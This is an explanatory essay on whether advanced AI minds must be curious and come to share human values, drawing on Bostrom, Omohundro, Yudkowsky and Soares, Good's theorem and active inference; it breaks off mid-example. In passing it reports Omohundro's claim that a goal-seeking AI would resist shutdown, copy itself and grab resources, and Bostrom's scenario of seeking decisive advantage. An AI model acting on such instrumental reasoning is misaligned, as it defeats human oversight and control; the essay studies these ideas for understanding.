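# Whether Advanced Minds Must Become Curious, and Whether Human and Machine Intelligence Would Converge

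## The argument from intelligence to curiosity to a shared outlook

Some people who write about artificial intelligence believe that any sufficiently advanced mind will be curious, and that curiosity will lead humans and intelligent machines to want and value much the same things. In *What Is The Machine Mind*, the blogger Jaanus writes, "I can't imagine a superintelligence that wouldn't be curious." (A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human.) He argues that a curious being wants a world with something to study, and that a universe with other minds is more interesting than an empty one, so the machine will side with life. Critics reply that this view projects a trait of the animals we know onto every possible mind.

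The first step, from intelligence to curiosity, is very old. Aristotle wrote in *Metaphysics*, around 350 BC, that "all men by nature desire to know". His evidence was that people love their senses, sight above all, even when they have no use for what they see. He also argued that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure, and that people took up philosophy only once they had secured the necessities of life, so they can't have wanted it for its usefulness. But Aristotle was writing about humans, and he thought other animals lived by appearances and memories, with little connected experience. What people do with their free time isn't direct evidence of what follows from being intelligent. The modern argument needs a claim about all advanced minds, including ones that nobody has built yet.

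Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An advanced mind needs knowledge to reach its goals.
2. So it will behave curiously, which here means investigating what is unknown or surprising, for whatever reason.
3. So it will have a curiosity drive (a motive that makes finding things out rewarding in itself) and will value knowledge for its own sake.
4. Minds that value knowledge for its own sake will come to share an outlook.
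5. A machine with that outlook would value humans.

Jaanus skips the first two steps by making the desire to explore part of the definition of a mind. To him, a system that merely sat and observed would be a sensor. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning all the matter in the universe into them. Jaanus answers that this machine would be "a stupid but powerful automaton" and not a true mind. He thereby concedes that a powerful system might not be a mind in his sense, in which case his conclusion doesn't cover it. The longer argument avoids this problem because it starts from something that any goal-seeking system needs.

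### Knowledge as a means

Critics mostly grant the first two steps, at least in outline. The reasoning depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach other goals. Catching a train is an instrumental goal for a commuter who needs to get to work, but riding that train may be a final goal for a trainspotter.

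In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He expected agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their final goals, because better information tends to improve decisions, whatever they are about. He imagined a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Even that machine would have reason to learn about tides, surveying methods and anything else that might make the count wrong.

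Bostrom qualified this claim, noting that learning takes time and effort and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The first step therefore supports a need for the knowledge that a goal requires, but not an appetite for knowledge in general, and the curious behaviour in the second step will stop wherever further learning is no longer worth the time and effort.

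That step is also imprecise because "unknown or surprising" combines two things that differ when we measure them. Information gain, measured in bits, is how much an agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. It equals the agent's uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards, where uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely hypotheses make 1 bit of uncertainty, so a test that settles which of them is true yields a gain of 1 bit.

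If you watch someone toss a coin that you already know to be fair, every toss is a surprise because you can't predict it. But after a thousand tosses you know no more about the coin or the next toss than you did at the start, so your information gain about both is zero. If instead the coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed, a single toss would have an expected gain of about 0.31 bits, since tails would prove the coin fair and heads would make it twice as likely to be two-headed as fair.

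A mind that sought surprise could watch flips of a fair coin forever, but one that sought information gain would stop, because further flips would teach it nothing about the coin. Neither surprise nor information gain measures how valuable the knowledge is. Learning whether the number of grains of sand on Boracay is odd or even provides a full bit of information, but hardly anyone has a use for it apart from Bostrom's hypothetical machine, whose goal is to count those grains.

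### From the behaviour to the love of knowledge

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, set out the standard objection in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people use "curiosity" to mean three things: the behaviours that help a mind figure out the world, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until an explanation turns up; the drive through which evolution produced those behaviours in us; and curiosity as an end, which people care about for its own sake and count as part of a good life. Soares grants that a capable AI will probably need the behaviours. He argues that this doesn't imply it will care about curiosity as an end, and he suspects it won't.

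The behaviour can occur alone. For example, a student with an exam in land law may read the textbook even though she finds it unbearably dull. She looks up the terms she doesn't know, and when two chapters seem to contradict each other, she rereads them until she sees why they don't. She is investigating what puzzles her, but she has no curiosity drive towards land law, since almost anything else interests her more. She also doesn't think the subject is worth knowing for its own sake, and she would stop reading if the university let her pass without the exam.

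The drive can also occur without the endorsement. Someone who stays up until one in the morning reading about a stranger's divorce finds it rewarding to learn what happened next, but may think the whole time that it isn't worth knowing. Conversely, a person can sincerely believe that her town's history is worth preserving and studying, and give money to the archive, without ever feeling any pull to go in.

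Soares makes the same point about survival, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot might avoid trucks because it has worked out that a collision would end the errand, without fearing death. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for most people in modern societies, though we would not normally say that they have a drive to do it.

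Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expanded the objection in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the third step wrongly assumes a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything, when it could instead calculate what is worth finding out. They also ask whether a mind that already investigated things for instrumental reasons would choose to give itself a drive to enjoy discovery, and compare this to a person wishing for a drug that made opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get into the car, and enjoying it more wouldn't get them to the shops any sooner and might distract them from going.

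The objection shows that the third step is not logically valid, because a mind could behave curiously without having a curiosity drive. It leaves open whether the minds that evolution or training actually produces tend to have one. A commenter under Soares's post raises this question. A mind that is already superintelligent can plan its way to curious behaviour, the commenter writes, "but how do you get there?" A mind that is still developing can't yet work out what will be worth learning, and an extra reward for finding things out lets it improve by playing freely. On this view, powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives unless their designers make a considerable effort to leave them out.

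Another commenter in the same thread expects the opposite, arguing that curiosity helps only when the surroundings hold some novelty but not too much, the learner can use and remember what it finds, and it lives long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a trained adult cat's brain into its skull, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot, and the robots can pool their experience. A robot cat might therefore need neither play nor curiosity. Both comments are conjectures, but experiments can test one point on which they disagree, which is whether learners do better with a reward for novelty, and in what surroundings.

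Yudkowsky and Soares concede that today's language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as happened with humans. Curiosity presumably spread among our ancestors because it helped them survive and reproduce, but people now want to know about distant galaxies without thinking of their offspring. So a useful behaviour has come to be wanted for its own sake at least once. Bostrom warned against assuming that this happens generally. He listed scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others and a taste for refined culture among the final values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence need not share.

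### Two senses of convergence

According to the fourth step, humans and the machine will converge if it values knowledge for its own sake. "Converge" can mean two quite different things here.

Convergence of representations means that different minds come to model the world in similar ways. Some of this is to be expected, because the minds are modelling the same world and inaccurate models will fail. Convergence of outlook means that they come to want and value similar things. Two generals on opposite sides of a river may have almost identical maps of it, and more accurate maps make them more dangerous to each other. The fourth step needs convergence of outlook, which cannot be inferred from evidence that two minds represent the world alike.

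Instrumental convergence does not establish a shared outlook either. Agents that all want energy and materials for different ends agree about what is useful, but that gives them a reason to compete. Even a shared final goal may not give them much of a shared outlook. Two minds that both value knowledge could want to use the same telescope on the same night, or be curious about entirely different things.

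The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, defends a claim similar to the fourth step. He expects an intelligence able to improve itself repeatedly to "naturally tend toward complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability" and away from the single-minded pursuit of one goal. His reason is that such systems are open-ended and self-organizing, and develop in close connection with their surroundings. This claim about how minds develop doesn't depend on their valuing knowledge, so it could be true even if the third step failed. It also doesn't establish a shared outlook, because a complex and adaptable mind can still pursue ends that humans would find repellent.

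Both senses of convergence differ from merging, a term sometimes used for physically joining human brains to computers. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace describes Goertzel's expectation that some people would choose to "fuse" with a superhuman mind. Engineers might manage such a fusion with a machine that shared none of our values, and two minds could arrive at the same values without being physically connected.

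Elon Musk is among the well-known supporters of the last step, that the machine would value humans. *maximal curiousity is not useful* describes the hope that his company, xAI, will build a "maximally curious" superintelligence. Another supporter is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, whose 2017 interview with The Hindu was titled *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In a quotation collected on organism.earth, he explains that AI scientists will want to know how they emerged from human civilization. But he limits the claim in a Boston Consulting Group interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, much as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs.

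A mind can also be interested in something without valuing it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the kinship people may feel with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. They argue that this warmth towards another creature's curiosity requires brain machinery beyond what makes people curious themselves. If they are right, a machine could love knowledge without feeling any warmth towards other beings that love it too.

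### Which evidence bears on which step

Decision theory bears on the first two steps because it gives conditions under which an agent with given goals gains by finding something out before it acts. Whether curious behaviour brings a drive with it is a factual question about how minds come to be. Researchers address it by studying animals that explore with no prospect of food or safety, and by training machines with and without a reward for novelty. Neither kind of research extends to valuing knowledge for its own sake, because a rat or a small network can seek out novelty without holding any view on what is worth knowing. Philosophers address that part of the third step, and the fourth step, by arguing about whether reason by itself commits a thinker to wanting knowledge, or to ends that all reasoners share.

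Language models allow a more direct check on the fourth step, because researchers can compare the models' representations of the world and apparent preferences with those of humans. But the models learned from human writing, so a resemblance would be weak evidence about minds with some other origin. The fifth step depends on what a mind devoted to knowledge would do with people, given that it could study other things and find other uses for the resources people need. Research on how people judge other minds can't confirm or refute any of the five steps, but it is relevant to how much weight to give Jaanus's feeling that a superintelligence without curiosity is impossible to imagine.

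## Decision theory: when knowledge is worth seeking

Suppose you are choosing between two options. Option A pays 50. Option B pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is 40. If you must choose now and care only about the average, A is the better choice. Now suppose someone offers to tell you first whether B will pay. Four times in ten the answer will be yes and you will take B's 100, and the other six times you will take A's 50. Your average payoff rises from 50 to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so the answer is worth 20 to you.

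That 20 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It makes more precise the claim that an advanced mind needs knowledge to reach its goals, because we can ask how much a particular piece of knowledge would help with a particular choice.

Less reliable information is worth less. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B is going to pay, comes out favourable with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A favourable result raises the chance that B pays from 0.4 to about 0.73. B is then worth about 73 on average, so you switch to it. After an unfavourable result, the chance that B pays is only 0.14, so you stay with A. Your average payoff over both results is 60, so the test is worth 10.

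A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would only raise B's chance to 0.5. B would then be worth 50, the same as A, so you would have no reason to switch.

| Test of whether B pays | Information gain | Average payoff | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 0 bits | 50 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 50 | 0 |
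| Right 80% of the time | 0.27 bits | 60 | 10 |
| Always right | 0.97 bits | 70 | 20 |

If B could pay at most 45, even the perfect test would be worth nothing, because A would be the better choice whatever you learned. The test would still provide 0.97 bits of information, so a curious person might want the result, but someone who cared only about the payoff would have no reason to run it.

### Good's theorem

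None of the tests in the table has a negative value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true in general. If information is free, then choosing after you learn it has an expected utility at least as high as choosing without it. (Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)

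Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle that Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. If each probability is correct for the evidence behind it, why should the bettor prefer the second? Good answered that acting on the fuller evidence never lowers the expected payoff and often raises it.

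His proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. In the example, A contributes 0.4 × 50 = 20 to your average from the cases in which B would have paid, and 0.6 × 50 = 30 from the cases in which it wouldn't. B contributes 40 and 0. If you choose now, you pick one option and add its two contributions, so the best you can do is 50 with A, since B gives 40. If you choose after learning the answer, you can take the larger contribution in each case and then add, which gives 40 + 30 = 70. The second method can't give less than the first, because you can still pick the same option in both cases.

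In general, let f(j, k) be what option j contributes to the average from the cases in which the investigation has result k. Good's proof rests on the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

where f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ. Here P(Hᵢ) is the probability of hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) is the probability of getting result k if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ is the utility of option j if it is true. The left side is the expected utility of choosing after the investigation, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal when a single option is at least as good as the others whatever the result, as A is when B can pay at most 45.

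Frank Ramsey proved a version of this result before Good, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note from the 1920s that he never published and that first appeared in print in 1990. Torsell shows that in 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets.

The theorem gives limited support to the first step of the argument from intelligence to curiosity. It implies that a rational agent has no reason to turn down free information. But the agent has a reason to seek that information only if it might change what the agent does. Otherwise, the agent is indifferent to it.

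Another version of the theorem concerns the accuracy of beliefs. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes Graham Oddie's 1997 proof that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs, and very often raises it. This only helps an agent that already wants accurate beliefs, so it does not show that rationality alone leads to a love of knowledge. A machine that wants to count the sand on Boracay will want accurate beliefs about sand because they improve the count, but Oddie's result gives it no reason to want accurate beliefs about anything else.

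### When an agent should refuse to know

The most common reason not to learn something is that it costs too much. If the 80% test in the example cost 12, you would end up with 48 on average and do better to take A without it. Learning also takes time, which can outweigh the benefit even when the information is free.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *The Value of Knowledge* that always accepting free information can be a mistake. If there is always more to learn and you can always postpone the decision, then accepting every offer means you never act, so you never use what you have learned. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after an investigation, so it doesn't support a policy of never choosing.

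Good also assumed that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates the assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a less drastic case. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you enjoy the suspense, and someone offers to tell you who the villain is before you choose. If you listen, you will end up reading the biography, so you should refuse. Some philosophers defend the theorem by arguing that this information isn't really free, because it spoils the suspense. The theorem then remains true, but less information is free than we might have thought.

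Knowledge can also hurt you by changing what other people do. A bank clerk is of no use to a robber who knows she doesn't have the combination to the safe. If she learned it and people could tell, she would be in more danger.

In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the other person has already acted. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and put a dollar in it. If you choose without help, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone who has seen inside the boxes now hands you a note naming one of them, but the note has only a 90% chance of being right. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff will fall to 90 cents. Bostrom makes a related point about the usual formal models, which assume that agents can't see into one another's minds. People can usually keep their thoughts private by staying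 quiet, but this may be harder for an AI system if other people can read its code.

The remaining exceptions concern agents that don't maximise expected utility in Good's sense. Pettigrew mentions several theories of choice that allow such exceptions, including Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility. On her theory, a cautious agent can weight the chance of doing better than the worst outcome at less than its probability. Suppose an agent squares that chance and is offered the free 80% test from the example. Without the test, it takes A for a certain 50. After a favourable result, B would have a 0.73 chance of paying, which the agent squares to 0.53, so it would value B at 53 and switch. Before the test, however, the plan of testing and following the result has a 0.88 chance of yielding at least 50 and a 0.32 chance of yielding 100. The agent values this plan at 0.88² × 50 + 0.32² ×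 50, or about 44. That is less than 50, so it refuses the test to avoid the 12% chance of choosing B and getting nothing.

Skyrms showed that the theorem also fails for agents who follow evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. His example is a variation on Newcomb's problem. You may take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected you to take only that one, and nothing if they expected you to take both. An evidential decision theorist takes the closed box alone, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Now suppose the predictor offers a look inside the closed box first, and predicts just as accurately for people who get this offer. Whatever the evidential decision theorist sees, she will then take both boxes, because that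 gets her another $1,000. But taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so she would rather not look.

Most of these exceptions arise only in unusual circumstances, and they do little to weaken the claim that advanced minds will want a good deal of knowledge. Relevance and the resources that learning requires matter more, because they apply to nearly everything an agent could find out.

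### Why exploration ends

An agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice can reuse what it learns. It has to balance exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the best option it knows).

Imagine a machine with two levers. You know that the first pays 0.6 every time. The second always pays the same amount too, but you don't know which: there is a 0.2 chance that it pays 1 on every pull, and a 0.8 chance that it never pays anything. If you have n pulls left and never touch the second lever, you will collect 0.6n. If you try it once and then use whichever lever is better, you can expect

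0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.6 × (n − 1) = 0.68n − 0.48.

The second total is larger only when n is more than 6. With 6 pulls left, the two strategies tie at 3.6. With 7, the expected total is 4.28 with the trial and 4.2 without it, and with 100 it is 67.52 with the trial and 60 without it.

The first pull of the unknown lever yields 0.2 on average, which is 0.4 less than the 0.6 you would have got from the known lever. You recover that loss only if you can use a good result often enough. If you try the unknown lever at all, the best time is therefore at the start, when you have the most pulls left to benefit from what you learn. You never need to test it twice, because one pull shows whether it is good.

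If the payoffs were noisy, you would need more than one pull to estimate a lever's average payoff. But each extra pull would tend to teach you less than the last, and at some point another would no longer be worth the payoff you gave up to make it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an imagined superintelligence that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, weighted by tastiness, but can't work out in advance which recipe is best. It might spend its first million years and one of its billion galaxies trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice, until the expected improvements became negligible. Then it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat only that kind until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

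Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a mind would look into every technology with the slightest chance of helping before it stopped exploring. This is their reply to the objection that it would stagnate and miss some technology that could have made better use of its galaxies. One galaxy is only a billionth of what it has, so it could use a whole galaxy for the search and still have almost everything left for cheesecake.

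In the example, a cheesecake's tastiness doesn't change once the agent has learned it. An agent in a changing world may have to keep exploring. If someone resets the second lever after every 100 pulls, so that it has a fresh 0.2 chance of being the good kind, it's worth trying once at the start of each block of 100 for as long as you play. If the resets came after every 5 pulls, it would never be worth trying, because a good result wouldn't last long enough to justify the trial. So how long curious behaviour lasts depends partly on how fast the surroundings change. A more intelligent agent won't necessarily explore for longer than a less intelligent one, and may well stop earlier if it learns more from each trial.

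An agent can also keep investigating indefinitely, even as the benefit diminishes, if no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom considers an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use its spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. An observer might mistake this for an insatiable desire to know, although the agent investigates only its paperclips and whatever helps it check them.

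### Knowledge and self-improvement as instrumental goals

In both cases, the investigation serves a final goal unrelated to knowledge. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that many different goals would lead to similar behaviour. He opened with a chess-playing robot, which sounds harmless, and claimed that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

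Omohundro first argued that any goal-seeking system would be inclined to model its own operation and improve itself. One reason is that improvements can be reused. A chess robot that finds a better way to analyse positions can use it in every later game, so even a long and demanding search for one may be worthwhile. To make such improvements, the robot needs to know how it works. Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would come to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If so, they would be the kind of agent that Good's theorem is about.

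Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense is different from a curiosity drive, because a chess robot could have a strong tendency to study itself without finding the study rewarding, and would lose the tendency if it became certain that there was nothing left to improve. Bostrom's tax return example was a comment on Omohundro's choice of word.

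Bostrom argues that better reasoning, like information, tends to improve decisions, so he expects many kinds of agent to pursue cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal.

An agent with one narrow goal might have a use for broad knowledge, because it can't foresee every decision it will face and a fact that is irrelevant today may matter later. If a fact has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering to any given decision, and these chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that it will matter at least once over 10,000 decisions. An agent that expects to exist for a very long time and can store facts easily might therefore collect a great many with no particular use in mind. This is probably the best argument for expecting an advanced mind to look curious about almost everything. But the agent would still value these facts only for their possible use, and would ignore any that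 it was sure would never affect a decision.

Even improvements in rationality can be useless to an agent. Bostrom's example is an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that each look favourable to it but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by keeping these inconsistencies, and removing them takes effort. An agent may even want to stay ignorant of some things, either because its final goals include that ignorance or because ignorance helps it make commitments that others will believe.

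He does describe one situation in which a rational agent would value becoming smarter very highly. If its goals have no natural limit, and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, cognitive enhancement could let it shape the future of life that began on Earth. An agent that meets fewer of these conditions has less to gain from improving its mind.

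### Whether calculation can replace curiosity

A mind could, then, have good reasons to investigate many things without enjoying any of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, with estimates of the value of information taking the place of human curiosity.

They consider an obvious difficulty: sometimes nobody can estimate the benefit in advance. For example, you might notice an odd-looking patch of dirt, have no reason to think it matters, dig anyway out of curiosity, and find buried treasure. It is hard to see how you could have calculated beforehand that digging was worthwhile.

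Their answer is that your sense of what is worth investigating comes from past cases. Evolution gave people instincts about which oddities tend to be worth attention, so a strange squawk from the bathroom makes you very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes you slightly curious, and finding your hand still attached to your wrist in the morning doesn't interest you at all. Another kind of mind could study the same cases and form the general idea of information that turns out to be valuable for reasons that weren't obvious. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating squawks, and of digging up odd patches only when digging takes little effort.

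The agent can follow this policy without guessing what is in the ground. Suppose 1 odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 2,000 minutes of the agent's time. On average, an odd patch is worth 2 minutes of digging. The agent should therefore always dig if digging takes 1 minute, and walk past if digging takes 10, however odd the patch looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that calculated the value of knowledge could do better than human curiosity, which is much older than science and often draws people to the wrong things. People long accepted Thor's anger as the explanation for thunderstorms, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics that really explains lightning. A calculating mind would pursue the most valuable knowledge without having to find it interesting, and it wouldn't waste time on puzzle games.

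They also claim that a mind without the drive would have no reason to add it, even if someone described how delightful discovery is. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine trying to persuade an AI that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. The AI considers turning itself into a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that it would then be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would spend some resources on being happy, leaving fewer for cubes. Since it judges every plan by the number of cubes, it refuses.

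A person would refuse the opposite offer for the same reason. If a pill would make you care only about titanium cubes, you could be certain that you would be glad afterward that you took it, but that wouldn't tempt you at all.

An AI that already calculates the value of information would have no more use for a curiosity pill than for the drug for enjoying car doors. Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have no reason to make that feeling depend on learning something new, because it could arrange to feel good all the time.

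I think of one gap as important here: the argument assumes that nobody else cares what the AI wants.

Bostrom lists situations in which an agent does have reason to change its final goals, and one is when others can see what those goals are. An agent that misses out on deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its word could make promise-keeping a final goal and let them check. Similarly, if people would cooperate only with an AI that truly loved knowledge, and could look inside it to make sure, the cube-maker might get more cubes by coming to love knowledge. This exception is narrow, but it means that "no reason to add it" holds only for a mind that gains nothing from other people's opinion of its motives.

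### How a mind gets to the point of calculating

A more serious reply starts from the fact that no real agent can do the full calculation. The commenter who asked Soares how a mind becomes superintelligent in the first place was making this point. To work out the exact value of an investigation, an agent has to consider every possible result and find the best option after each. Just 20 yes-or-no observations have 1,048,576 possible sequences of results. The calculation also takes time, so the agent would have to decide whether it was worth doing, and that decision takes time too.

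The agent also needs a list of hypotheses. In Good's proof it already has one, with a probability for each, and only has to find out which hypothesis is true. A newborn baby doesn't know that language exists, so it can't estimate what it would gain by listening to people talk. On this view, a mind needs a curiosity drive at first, and without one it would never become capable enough to calculate what is worth learning.

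Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first part of this. The textbook definition adds up the benefits of each specific answer, but a mind that has grasped the general idea can use rougher estimates of how likely a kind of information is to be useful later. The policy about odd patches of dirt is one such estimate and takes almost no computation. They also say their claim doesn't depend on every AI coldly calculating. They use "value of information" to name a job that many kinds of reasoning could do, and they expect real AIs will probably do it in some third way, neither human curiosity nor pure calculation.

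This addresses the worry about computing power better than the worry about beginners, because an agent can't learn that odd patches are worth digging up until it has dug some up or learned from someone who did. But a beginner needs only some source of exploration, which doesn't have to be a curiosity drive. A learner that picks an option at random one time in ten will eventually try the second lever without calculating anything or finding novelty rewarding. Another learner might start from records of what other agents tried and what happened to them. Whether a curiosity drive works better than these alternatives is an empirical question, which researchers have tested by letting reward functions evolve in simulation.

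Yudkowsky and Soares write that if designers reward an AI early on for exploring at random, it might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these very likely wouldn't look exactly like human curiosity. But they think an AI that began with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation once it could. Its resources are finite, so wasting fewer of them on useless discoveries would get it more of whatever else it wants.

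That prediction seems right for an AI that treats its curiosity as a habit it picked up in training, but much less convincing for one that has come to want discoveries for their own sake. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them in the future if it still has them. The titanium cubes illustrate the same reasoning. An AI that wanted discoveries as well as cubes would predict that it would make fewer discoveries without its love of discovery, and it would count that as a loss. It wouldn't consider discoveries with no other use a waste of resources, any more than it would cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to seek knowledge in an emotional way.

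So the same reasoning that stops a mind from adding a love of knowledge would stop a mind that already had one from removing it. Since almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), becoming more intelligent needn't make a mind gain or lose a love of knowledge. Whether it has one then depends largely on whether the process that produced it made it want knowledge for its own sake, or only gave it habits of investigation that it would drop when they stopped being useful. One way to tell the difference is to offer a creature information it can't use and see whether it will give anything up to get it, as some animals do.

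## Philosophical arguments that reason brings a desire for knowledge and shared ends

Decision theory gives an agent reasons to investigate, but leaves open whether the agent wants knowledge for its own sake. Some thinkers believe they can settle that question without studying any particular creature. They argue that seeking knowledge, or coming to share ends with other reasoners, is part of being a lasting system, an agent, an explainer or a rational being. If one of these arguments worked, it would also apply to machines that nobody has built yet.

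### Active inference and the dark room

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the fact that living things persist. A healthy fish is almost never on a riverbank, so the riverbank is a surprising place for a fish to be. According to Friston's free-energy principle, every system that persists avoids states that are surprising for its kind.

Surprise here means −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the system's model of the world assigned to what it senses. Something it expected with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and something with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise and is easier to calculate. A system can reduce its free energy by correcting its beliefs, or by acting so that it senses what it expected. Friston and his colleagues call this account of action "active inference".

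It seems that such a creature should avoid anything new, since it could keep surprise to a minimum by staying in a dark, quiet room until it died. Few animals do this, and critics call the mismatch the dark-room problem.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents its answer as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. Evolution and experience have given people a model that leads them to expect light, food and company, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them, even though the sensations there hardly vary and are in that sense predictable. In symbols, the dark room minimises H(s), the average surprise of the sensations taken by themselves, whereas an organism minimises H(s | m), their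 average surprise given its model m.

This explains why people leave dark rooms, but it rules out the claim that all lasting systems explore. Friston himself points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves, so a dark room suits them. The adult sea squirt also persists, though it stays fixed to one rock for life. So a creature can persist without even behaving curiously, as long as its behaviour suits its model and surroundings.

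Thornton illustrates the point with imaginary robots that film a football match. They all minimise surprise and all detect the same pink blob in the corner of the picture, but each assigns probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A robot that considers untextured areas improbable wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The most sophisticated one works out that the blob is an elephant on the pitch, and flees. The robot that found the flag was minimising surprise, just like the one that did nothing, though someone watching might call it curious.

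Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model has the lowest average free energy in its surroundings. Clark isn't convinced, because a single woodland supports many kinds of animals and it's hard to see what would make one of them the best. Even if Friston is right, the best robot for an unchanging cave may be one that stays still.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a related complaint about goals. According to active inference, you reach for a slice of pizza by predicting that your hand is reaching and then moving it to make the prediction true. Schwarz argues that some other part of the mind must supply such predictions, because it would be a miraculous coincidence if people just happened to predict pleasant and useful things. If he is right, one system might predict itself eating pizza and another might predict itself making paperclips, and the theory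 would give us no reason to expect their goals to converge.

### Where the information term comes from

Leaving a dark room isn't the same as going out to look for something new, as Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. To explain active exploration, supporters of the theory say that agents choose the plans with the lowest expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split this quantity into two terms. For a plan π,

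G(π) ≈ −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here o is what the agent will observe, x is the hidden state of the world that produces the observation, and E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen under the plan. The preference term, −E[log p̃(o)], is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers, because p̃(o) is high for preferred observations. The other term subtracts the information gain. D measures how far the agent's beliefs about x will move, from Q(x | π) before the observation to Q(x | o) after it. Since the agent tries to minimize G, it will accept a less preferred outcome if it expects to learn enough.

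Suppose an agent can open one of three doors, and its preferences give a probability of 0.7 to warmth and 0.3 to cold. The room behind door A is always warm. The room behind door B is either always warm or always cold, with equal chances, and the agent would find out which by going in. Behind door C, a faulty heater blows warm or cold at random. The agent already knows this, so going in would teach it nothing.

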